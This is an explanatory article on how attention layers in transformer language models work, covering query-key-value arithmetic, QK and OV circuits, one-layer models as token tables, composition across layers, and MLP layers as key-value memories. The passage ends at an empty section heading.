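# Attention in transformers: what is computed for each input and what is stored in the weights

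## What does an attention layer compute?

Attention carries information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. For each word, an attention layer compares that word with the words before it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average vectors computed from those words. Training fixes the numbers that govern the comparison, but the layer computes new averaging weights for each text. Researchers use the word "weights" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion, so "parameters" is the safer name for the numbers that training sets.

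### Origin in machine translation

By 2014 several groups had built translation systems out of two neural networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, since a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. Their system kept one vector for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored every source vector against the decoder's current state, normalised the scores to add up to one, and gave the decoder the sum of the source vectors weighted by those scores. They described this as "a mechanism of attention", and the name is still used.

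On English-to-French translation, the change raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The new design scored 21.50 when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, which still beat the old design trained on the longer ones. This fits the suspicion about the bottleneck. Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights. To translate "European Economic Area", the system had to begin with the French word "zone", and the weight for that word fell on "Area", skipping the two adjectives. For the next two French words, the weight moved back one English word at a time.

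Both networks in that system were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time, and attention was an addition to them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. They also applied attention within a single sentence, so that the vector for each word draws on the vectors of other words in the same sentence (self-attention), and they named the resulting network the transformer. A transformer can process all the words of a training text in parallel, and any two words are one step apart, whereas in a recurrent network the number of steps grows with the distance between them. The larger of their two models reached 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier result, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. The transformer still had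 an encoder and a decoder, but many later language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, keep only the decoder.

### The parts of a transformer language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 tokens in the English–German model of 2017). A token's place in the text is its position. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This task is called next-token prediction. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

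An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector. The model keeps one such vector for each position, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The representation of a position at a given layer is the value of its vector at that layer.

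Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers. An MLP layer multiplies the representation at one position by a parameter matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the 2017 transformer, the first matrix expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, the non-linear function set the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix reduced the result to 512. The layer applies the same two matrices at every position and moves no information between positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final representation into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also includes layer normalisation,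 a rescaling of the representation before each layer, which most descriptions of attention omit for simplicity.

Without attention layers, the representation at each position could depend only on the token at that position, so the model could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues make this point about a transformer with no layers. Adding MLP layers would not change this, because they also work on one position at a time.

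### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each has four parameter matrices of its own, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write xᵢ for the representation at position i. The head begins by multiplying each representation by the first three matrices, which gives three shorter vectors:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q (the query), kᵢ = xᵢW_K (the key), vᵢ = xᵢW_V (the value)

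Loosely, the query describes what kind of position would be relevant to position i, the key describes a position so that it can be matched against queries, and the value is the content that a position passes on. These roles follow from where each vector enters the formula, and nobody programs them into the matrices. The query and key vectors have length d, which was 64 in the 2017 transformer. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common sizes.

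The head then computes an attention score for each pair of positions, the scaled dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so a typical score before the division would be about √d in size, or 8 when d = 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the normalisation that follows into a range where the gradients, which training uses to adjust the parameters, become extremely small. Dividing by √d brings the typical size back to 1.

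Position i may use only positions up to and including i, because the model has to predict token i+1 without access to it. The causal mask enforces this by setting the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity. This allows training to evaluate a prediction at every position of a text in a single pass.

The softmax function now converts the scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

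Masked positions get a weight of exactly zero, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The remaining weights are positive and add up to one. Because of the exponential, a score that is higher by 1 gives a weight about 2.7 times as large, and a score that is higher by 3 gives a weight about 20 times as large. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to all the unmasked positions in a particular text. A position "attends to" another when its weight on that other position is high.

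What remains is the averaging. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight, and W_O brings the sum back to the length of the residual stream, where the model adds it to the vector already there:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + (aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ)W_O

If the queries, keys and values of all positions are stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation up to W_O is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, the formula from the 2017 paper. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still writes a head's contribution in this form. W_Q and W_K affect only where a head attends, and W_V and W_O affect only what it adds as a result. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the pairs as two separate units, the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

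### A worked example

In this example, a head has d = 2 and the current token's query is (2, 0). The two preceding tokens are A, with key (2, 0) and value (10, 0), and B, with key (0, 1) and value (0, 10). To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore the current token's own key and leave out W_O.

The dot product of the query with A's key is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4, and with B's key it is 2×0 + 0×1 = 0. Division by √2 gives scores of 2.83 and 0. Their exponentials are 16.9 and 1, so the attention weights are 16.9/17.9 = 0.94 and 1/17.9 = 0.06. The weighted sum of the values is (9.4, 0.6), which is nearly all A. (Without the division by √2 the weights would have been 0.98 and 0.02, a first taste of how large scores sharpen the pattern.)

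Two other texts run through the same head as follows.

| Earlier tokens, in order | Scores | Attention weights | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2.83, 0 | 0.94, 0.06 | (9.4, 0.6) |
| B, A | 0, 2.83 | 0.06, 0.94 | (9.4, 0.6) |
| A, B, A | 2.83, 0, 2.83 | 0.49, 0.03, 0.49 | (9.7, 0.3) |

If A and B swap places, their attention weights swap too. If a second A is added to the text, the two copies split the weight that one of them had before, with 0.49 each, and B's weight drops to 0.03 (the rounded figures add up to slightly more than one). The current token matters just as much. In the first text, a query of (0, 2) would give A a weight of 0.20 and B a weight of 0.80, so the output would draw mostly on B. The trained parameters are the same in all these cases.

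### Position, several heads and several layers

The first two rows of the table have the same output, although their tokens are in a different order. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that attention in general loses the order of a sentence, apart from the effect of the causal mask, so the model needs information about position from another source. The 2017 transformer added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding. Rotary position embedding, now the most common method, rotates each query and key, two entries at a time, through angles proportional to the token's position. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that position affects the score between a query at position m and a key at position n only through the difference between their rotations, which depends only on the distance m − n.

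A single head computes one weighted average at each position. If a token requires information from two places for different purposes, that average blends them. Vaswani and colleagues therefore used eight heads in every layer, each with vectors of 64 numbers. Since 8 × 64 = 512, the eight heads together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as joining the eight results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix W_O and adding up the outputs. Heads in the same layer therefore do not influence one another, which makes it much easier to study a head in isolation.

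A head can influence heads in later layers. In the first layer, a representation contains only its own token and perhaps its position, so the queries and keys depend on little else. From the second layer on, it also contains whatever earlier heads have added. Suppose a first-layer head has copied something from "red" to the position of "car" in "the red car". A head in the next layer can then match on the combination of "red" and "car". This use of an earlier head's output is called composition. In the worked example, A had the same key wherever it appeared. That holds only in the first layer, before position is added. In later layers, a token's key also depends on the tokens before it.

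The number of scores grows with the square of the length of the text. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 scores for each head, and a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Much of the design work since 2017 has gone into reducing the computation and memory that attention needs. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, finds recent models structurally similar to GPT-2 of 2019, except that they use rotary positions instead of the older kind and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Other models differ more from GPT-2. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), which lists 59 published architectures, reports that Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, has only one layer of full attention for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet. The Gated DeltaNet layers carry forward a running summary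 of fixed size instead of computing a softmax over all earlier positions, so the attention formula describes only a quarter of the layers that move information between positions.

### The same parameters, a different pattern

A trained transformer uses the same parameters for every text but computes its attention pattern from the text it is given. The same distinction separates two kinds of knowledge, stored associations and in-context computation. A stored association is a link that training has written into the parameters, available for any input, such as the tendency of "Barack" to precede "Obama" (an example from Elhage and colleagues). In-context computation produces a result that depends on relations in the current text, beyond what the tokens usually imply. A very small instance is finding which earlier token matches the current one, as the head in the example does.

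The activations in both attention and MLP layers vary with the text, but an MLP layer always multiplies its input by matrices fixed in training. In attention, the query is multiplied by keys that, like the query itself, are computed from the text. *Linear-Time Global Visual Modeling without Explicit Attention* (2026), a paper on image models, shows that for a single query, softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V has the form of a two-layer MLP in which Kᵀ and V replace the trained matrices and are computed anew for each input.

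A closer comparison is with layers that also move information between positions but use fixed weights. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced an image classifier that divides an image into patches and combines them using learned parameters that are the same for every image. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method for text. Its layer contains a matrix with one row and one column for each position, 128 by 128 for a text of 128 tokens, and the entry in row i and column j determines how much position j contributes to position i. *FNet* (Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) mixed the positions with a Fourier transform, whose coefficients are not learned.

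In the worked example, a fixed layer with weights 0.94 for the first position and 0.06 for the second returns (9.4, 0.6) for the text A, B, as attention does. For B, A it returns (0.6, 9.4), because the larger weight belongs to the first position, where B now stands. In the text models of Liu and colleagues, training consistently produced matrices whose entries depended mainly on the distance between two positions. Such a matrix can select the token two places back, but it cannot select a token that matches the current one wherever it stands, because the right entries would differ from text to text.

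That limit applies to the mixing step, not to the whole network. Several fixed layers with MLP layers between them can compute functions that depend on content in complicated ways. Liu and colleagues also multiply the mixed numbers by unmixed ones, so even one of their layers produces products of numbers from two positions. If we ignore the softmax, attention produces products of three factors, one each from a query, a key and a value.

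A head's attention pattern can vary with the input, but the head may compute nearly the same attention weights for every text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) investigated how much trained models depend on this variation by replacing the patterns of trained heads with constant averages.

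## Which parts of attention are fixed by training, and can they be written out as a table?

Training fixes an attention head's parameters, so in the first layer a given pair of tokens always produces the same score, apart from the effect of position. A researcher could write all these scores in a table before the model reads any text. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) shows how to describe an entire transformer with such tables, provided that it has only one attention layer and no MLP layers. The model must still compute the softmax for each input, because each token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores. In a second layer, the scores themselves also depend on the rest of the input, because the heads work on representations that earlier heads have changed.

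### The QK and OV circuits

If we write the dot product of a query and a key as a matrix product, the attention score becomes

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ / √d = xᵢ(W_QW_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ / √d

The score depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QK = W_QW_Kᵀ, called the QK circuit, so neither matrix means much on its own. If we doubled every entry of W_Q and halved every entry of W_K, all the queries and keys would change, but the scores would stay the same.

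A similar step works for the output. The attention weights are single numbers, so W_O can move inside the weighted sum:

(aᵢ₁x₁W_V + … + aᵢᵢxᵢW_V)W_O = aᵢ₁x₁(W_VW_O) + … + aᵢᵢxᵢ(W_VW_O)

The OV circuit, the product W_OV = W_VW_O, determines what position j contributes per unit of attention, which is the same for every position that attends to j. Real models do not compute attention through products like this one, because that would be far slower. Elhage and colleagues use them only for analysis.

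Both products are large matrices with low rank. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 entries, so W_QK and W_OV each have 768 rows and 768 columns. But each head's queries, keys and values have only 64 entries, so each product has a rank of at most 64, meaning every row is a combination of the same 64 rows or fewer. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes for the OV circuit, a head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. Two heads can use separate subspaces and have no effect on each other.

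### A one-layer model as a set of tables

Elhage and colleagues trained small attention-only models, most of them with 12 heads of size 64 in each layer. In a one-layer model of this kind, the final representation at position i is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the heads. The unembedding matrix, U, converts it into the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. Multiplying out gives

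logits at i = xᵢU + (aᵢ₁x₁W_OVU + … + aᵢᵢxᵢW_OVU), with one bracket like this for each head

Every x in this formula is a row of the embedding matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. All the model's parameters therefore fit into three kinds of table, each with one row and one column per token.

| Table | Formula | Entry in row A, column B |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram table, one for the whole model | EU | How much the current token A raises the logit of B as the next token |
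| QK table, one for each head | EW_QKEᵀ/√d | The attention score between the current token A and an earlier token B |
| OV table, one for each head | EW_OVU | How much token A raises the logit of B if it receives all the attention |

A head's QK and OV tables together describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens may stand between the earlier token and the current one. They found many by searching the tables for large entries. For example, if "Israel" occurs earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

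Most heads in these one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV tables raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and their QK tables direct attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads by computing the eigenvalues of each OV table. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted group of tokens that together raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copy significantly. The measure is imperfect because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

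Even copying does not quite fit the idea of a lookup, because the table is fixed but the prediction depends on which tokens are in the text. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a very primitive form of in-context learning. The QK table limits copying to places where the statistics of the training data made the token plausible.

A few heads in these models attend mainly by position, for example to the current or previous token, so token tables do not describe them. This is a minor problem for the lookup view, because GPT-2 small adds one of 1,024 position vectors to each token's embedding, and a table with 1,024 extra rows and columns would cover those vectors too.

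Elhage and colleagues call the one-layer model "a compressed Chinese room", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They think no algorithmic mystery remains in such a model, although its tables are far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

### How large are the tables?

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a table of token pairs has 50,257² entries, or about 2.5 billion. The QK table of a first-layer head comes from 98,304 of the head's own parameters (64 × 768 for queries and the same number for keys) and the embedding matrix, which all heads share. Each entry is the dot product of two vectors of 64 numbers, so the table's rank is at most 64.

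A table of such low rank can hold a general pattern, though not 2.5 billion unrelated numbers. Suppose a head should attend to earlier copies of the current token. The exact table for this has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its rank is 50,257. If each token instead gets a random unit vector in 64 dimensions, the vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with another token's vector is typically about 0.125 above or below zero. Scaled up, these scores usually let the softmax pick out the copy. The same parameters also cover pairs of tokens that never occurred together in the training data. We would therefore be wary of treating the size of the table as a measure of how much the head has memorised.

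A table with a row for every possible text would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, texts of ten tokens alone would need 50,257¹⁰ rows, or about 10⁴⁷. A transformer can store only much smaller pieces, which it combines when it reads a text. The plausible version of the lookup claim is that these pieces are table entries and the model only adds them up.

### Errors forced by the factored form

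Even in a one-layer model, a head does not store skip-trigrams separately. Its contribution is a product of two factors:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

Here a is the earlier token, b the current token and c the next token. The first factor is the attention weight, which comes from the QK table, and the second is the entry in the OV table. Neither factor depends on both b and c.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "keep" gets an attention weight of 0.67 whether the current token is "in" or "at", and that the OV table has entries of 4 from "keep" to "mind" and from "keep" to "bay". After "in", the head adds 0.67 × 4 ≈ 2.7 to the logit of "mind", as it should, but it adds the same amount to "bay". It does the same after "at", so the head boosts "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as much as the real phrases.

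No other choice of numbers in this head avoids the error. Attention weights are positive, so a head that raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" must raise both words after both prepositions. Other parts of the model can compensate. The bigram table could lower "mind" after "at", or two heads could each handle one phrase. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in the tables, although they say they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting. They think the factored form probably benefits the model overall despite the errors, but they did not measure how much the errors hurt its predictions.

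A table with a separate entry for every triple would avoid this problem, but it would need 50,257³ entries, or about 127 trillion. The errors are useful evidence because they follow from the factored form and would not be expected from a full list of memorised triples.

### The softmax makes tokens compete

The QK table contains scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens in the text. For example, "keep" has a weight of 0.67 if its score is 3 and there are ten other tokens with scores of 0, since exp(3) is about 20 and 20/(20 + 10) is about 0.67. Adding one more token, with a score of 6, changes no table entry. But exp(6) is about 403, so the weight of "keep" falls to 20/433, or about 0.05, and its contribution to "mind" falls from 2.7 to 0.2.

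Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote and also point out that scores in different rows of a QK table are not comparable. Adding 5 to every entry in a row would not change any attention weight. A score matters only relative to the other scores in its row whose tokens are in the text.

Competition also lets a one-layer model do things that a sum of independent skip-trigrams cannot. Suppose some texts describe a lamp with two switches, the first "up" or "down" and the second "left" or "right". The lamp is on for "up, left" and "down, right", and off otherwise. If each word adds a fixed amount to the logit of "on" relative to "off", the amounts for "up" and "left" must add up to a positive number, and so must those for "down" and "right", so the sum of all four is positive. But the amounts for "up" and "right" must add up to a negative number, and so must those for "down"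 and "left", which makes the same sum negative. No set of fixed amounts can satisfy both conditions.

Two attention heads can solve the problem. If "down" is present, one head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, that head attends to the second switch, favouring "on" for "left" and "off" for "right". If "up" is present, the other head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, it also attends to the second switch, but favours "off" for "left" and "on" for "right". In each head, the word for the first switch affects the output only by drawing attention away from the second switch.

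The tables describe the parameters exactly, but reading their entries one at a time doesn't reveal how the model behaves. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model on a text, recording its attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns held constant. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV and bigram entries add up. Layer normalisation aside, the only nonlinearity in a one-layer attention-only model is in the calculation of the attention pattern.

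*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves a lower bound for one-layer softmax transformers on function composition, the task of applying one function to the result of another. An example is finding the home town of Ana's manager from a text that lists each person's manager and home town. The lower bound means that a model of a given size cannot do some versions of the task, whatever its parameters are. The proof holds even if the model calculates with unlimited precision.

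### Composition from the second layer on

Let xᵢ still be the token's embedding, and write uᵢ for what one first-layer head has added to it. Apart from the division by √d, the score of a second-layer head is then

(xᵢ + uᵢ)W_QK(xⱼ + uⱼ)ᵀ = xᵢW_QKxⱼᵀ + uᵢW_QKxⱼᵀ + xᵢW_QKuⱼᵀ + uᵢW_QKuⱼᵀ

The term xᵢW_QKxⱼᵀ is an entry in a token table. The earlier head has changed the query in uᵢW_QKxⱼᵀ, the key in xᵢW_QKuⱼᵀ, and both in uᵢW_QKuⱼᵀ. Elhage and colleagues call changing the query Q-composition and changing the key K-composition. For example, if a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, a second-layer head can use K-composition to find positions that follow a particular token, as induction heads do.

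An earlier head can also change a later head's values, which is called V-composition. This changes what the later head moves but not its attention pattern. The two heads then act as one "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. For instance, two heads that each attend to the previous token together fetch information from two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 9,504 ways to pair a head with one in a later layer.

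These expressions still contain fixed tables. The K-composition term, for example, is a weighted sum of entries from the token table EW_QKW_OVᵀEᵀ, where W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one. Training fixes this table, but the weights in the sum are the earlier head's attention weights, which depend on the text. A second-layer head can therefore give the same two tokens different scores in different texts.

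The number of terms also grows quickly with each layer. With 12 heads in each layer, the residual stream after the first layer contains 13 parts, one from the embedding and one from each head, so a second-layer score contains 13² = 169 terms. A third-layer score contains 13⁴ = 28,561. If GPT-2 small had no MLP layers, a score in its twelfth layer would contain 13²², or about 3 × 10²⁴ terms. But it does have MLP layers, and their non-linear functions prevent us from multiplying out the expression at all. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP layers contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they consider their lack of progress on these layers the main weakness of their work.

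Elhage and colleagues measured how much composition a trained two-layer attention-only model uses. They multiplied an earlier head's OV circuit by a later head's QK or OV circuit and compared the size of the product with that of random matrices. They initially reported only K-composition, all of it with a single first-layer head. After correcting an error in their software, they found more composition. In particular, two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a separate test, removing the combined contribution of the virtual attention heads made little difference to the model's predictions, though Elhage and colleagues expect these heads to matter more in larger models.

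A head can store patterns by itself early in training and do less of this later. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) followed the heads of a two-layer model through training. At first, a group of heads in each layer appeared to memorise simple multigrams (recurring patterns of several tokens) independently. Later, the first-layer heads began to forget some of these multigrams, and their K-composition scores with the second-layer heads changed together. The paper interprets this as a shift to a supporting role, while the second-layer heads specialised in more complex patterns such as nested brackets.

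*Attention with Markov* shows how a second layer changes what transformers learn from artificial data. Its training texts are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Single-layer transformers stored these probabilities in their parameters, which is close to a pure lookup table, although they often got stuck predicting only how common each token was overall. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads and learned to estimate the probabilities from each new text.

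Composition also occurs in models trained on ordinary text. Pavlick and co-authors (2024) found that in two language models, earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them. In GPT-2, a three-dimensional subspace marks the positions of items in a list, and changing a representation within this subspace changes which item the representation indexes.

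### From tokens to features

Beyond the first layer, tokens are often unsuitable as the rows and columns of a table, because the representation at each position contains much more than the token there. The table can instead use features, which are directions in representation space that stand for recognisable properties. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each representation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

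Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried this on all the heads of GPT-2 small. They took 24,576 input features from an existing autoencoder and trained a new autoencoder with 2,048 output features for each head. The QK circuit then gives an attention score for every pair of input features, and the value matrix gives how much each input feature promotes or suppresses each output feature. A table of feature pairs has about 604 million entries for each head, so they searched for the few that matter. For each output feature, they selected the 100 input features that promote it most and then, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They kept the highest-ranked of the resulting 10,000 pairs.

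They describe three kinds of rule, including skip-gram rules, which have the same form as skip-trigrams. In their illustration, a Canadian city earlier in the text and the current word "speaks" together promote "English". One real first-layer feature activates at "then" if "If" occurred earlier, and a single pair of input features accounts for most of its behaviour.

An absence rule suppresses an output. For example, "Montreal" followed by "speaks" should count against "English", although Montreal is a Canadian city. In GPT-2 small, one feature is active at the "com" of a web address because the head attends to the preceding "://". When the address contains "twitter", that token competes with "://" in the softmax, draws more attention, and slightly suppresses the feature. The feature therefore marks the ends of web addresses that do not contain "twitter".

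Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. They isolated only a few examples, so it is hard to say how common counting rules are.

The paper tests the skip-gram rules on 100 output features sampled from each head, using the rules to predict whether each feature will be active in a given text. It concludes that around 100 rules per feature describe a majority of features well. The predictions are worse in higher layers, where features also need more rules.

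The test was fairly lenient. It covered only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. The positive examples were the texts that activated the feature most, and the negative examples were random texts in which it was inactive. Few of the negative examples would have resembled the positive ones, so a rule that was too broad could easily pass, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore read the result as evidence that skip-gram rules capture the clearest cases of many features, especially in early layers, but as much weaker evidence that the rules reproduce what a head computes.

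Absence rules are one reason for this caution. Friedman and colleagues report them for over a quarter of first-layer features in one place and over a third of first-layer skip-gram features in another, and say they become more common in higher layers. These are rough estimates, because the search considered only the highest-scoring pair for each feature. The effect is less frequent in ordinary text, where only 5 to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distracting feature. To check that the distraction was real, they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts, and the output feature became less active with each copy. They ran this check only in the first layer.

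The rules also assume that one feature at each position determines what the head does, and that the same feature both attracts attention and supplies the content. A head that copies adjectives from the previous position breaks the second assumption, because position determines where it attends and the word's meaning determines what it passes on. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for the units directly in the joint variation of queries and keys.

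In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues can translate the input side of a rule back into tokens, because each embedding belongs to one token. In later layers, earlier heads and MLP layers produce each input feature, so a complete rule would have to include the conditions that activate it. In an attention-only model, these conditions become longer and longer patterns, such as a before b before c. If the model also has MLP layers, they can offer only approximate descriptions that leave those layers out.

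## How does a lookup in the text differ from a lookup in the weights?

Token tables and feature rules describe attention heads but not MLP layers. Attention has the form of an MLP layer whose matrices come from the text, so we can also describe an MLP layer as a lookup whose keys and values are fixed during training.

Many introductions call attention a soft dictionary lookup. In programming, a dictionary stores pairs of keys and values, and looking up a key returns its value. An ordinary dictionary needs an exact match, whereas attention averages all the values, weighting each by how well its key matches.

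Both processes can be described as lookups, but their entries come from different places. Suppose a text gives Ana's locker code as 4172 and Ben's as 9035, and ends with "Ana's code is". Training cannot have put these pairs into the weights, so the model has to create the entries while it reads. This requires composition, because an earlier attention head has to add "Ana" to the representation of the digits before a later head can find them by her name. To complete "The capital of France is", by contrast, the model needs an association stored in its weights.

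### Two formulas side by side

For a position with representation x and query q, the two layers compute

MLP layer: f(xKᵀ)V, with K and V learned in training

attention head: softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, with K and V computed from the text

Geva, Schuster and colleagues wrote the MLP layer in this form, without its bias terms, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each row of K is a key, and the same row of V is its value. The layer's non-linear function f turns the dot product of x with each key into a coefficient for that key's value. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out the resemblance to attention. The formulas are similar enough that one layer can do both jobs. Geva and colleagues mention a 2019 model that moved the MLP parameters into the attention layers as a permanent set of extra keys and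 values, and say that this works in practice.

| | MLP layer | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the entries | Training | The current text, multiplied by W_K and W_V |
| How long they last | Until someone retrains or edits the model | Until the program discards the text |
| How many there are | A fixed number, often four times the length of the residual stream | One for each token so far |
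| Effect of changing one key | Can change the output for any text, but only through that entry | Changes the output for this text only, and shifts the weights of all the other entries |

The last row reflects the competition that the softmax creates. Entries in an MLP layer don't compete, because each gets its coefficient separately. An entry is also much easier to change in attention, since a user can change a word in the prompt. This changes the word's key and value, and through composition it can change those of later tokens.

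### What an MLP layer's entries contain

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 entries in each MLP layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and, for each key, collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that gave it the highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and these patterns covered 65 to 80% of the sentence beginnings. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow. For example, one first-layer key has its highest coefficients for texts ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common from layer 10 on. For example, the texts for one key in layer 16 were about television shows.

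The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues used the output embedding matrix to find the token that each value promotes most, and checked whether this token came next in its key's top example. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, and in higher layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. They suggest that the lower layers may use different coordinates from the output, in which case the test would miss what their values contain. Some values are easy to interpret. One in layer 15 promotes "each", and "each" is the next word in 68% of its key's top 50 examples, including "But when bees and wasps resemble".

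A typical lookup in an MLP layer also involves many entries at once. Between 10 and 50% of a layer's entries were active for a typical text. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that the layer's total output promoted most was not the top token of any single entry. When an entry's top token did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the".

We think these results are good evidence that the keys detect patterns, but much weaker evidence that each entry holds one fact. Only one student examined each key, and saw only its strongest examples. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same interpretation of MLP layers and reaches the conclusion given in its title.

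Attention parameters can also store associations, as the skip-trigrams of one-layer models show. Studies that locate facts in trained models mostly point to the MLP layers, but we should not assume that all stored knowledge is there. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) proved that one attention layer can memorise the next token for at least Hd + D different texts, where H is the number of heads, d the dimension of each head and D the dimension of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, this is 12 × 64 + 768 = 1,536 texts. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist. But when they trained small models to memorise pairs of tokens, capacity grew faster with the number of heads than the theorem guarantees.

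### The key-value cache

When a model generates text, each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The causal mask stops later tokens from affecting these keys and values, so the program can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. This cache holds the table that the model builds from the text.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and for each token, every head adds a 64-number key and a 64-number value to the cache, for a total of 18,432 numbers. At the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, the cache holds about 19 million numbers, compared with the model's roughly 124 million parameters. Grouped-query attention makes the cache smaller, but it still grows with every token. Deleting the cache leaves the parameters unchanged.

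Because of composition, an entry can carry information about tokens other than its own. Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *State Space Attention* that when a model deletes part of its cache to save memory, the remaining keys and values in deeper layers can therefore still carry some information about the deleted tokens.

### Attention without the softmax

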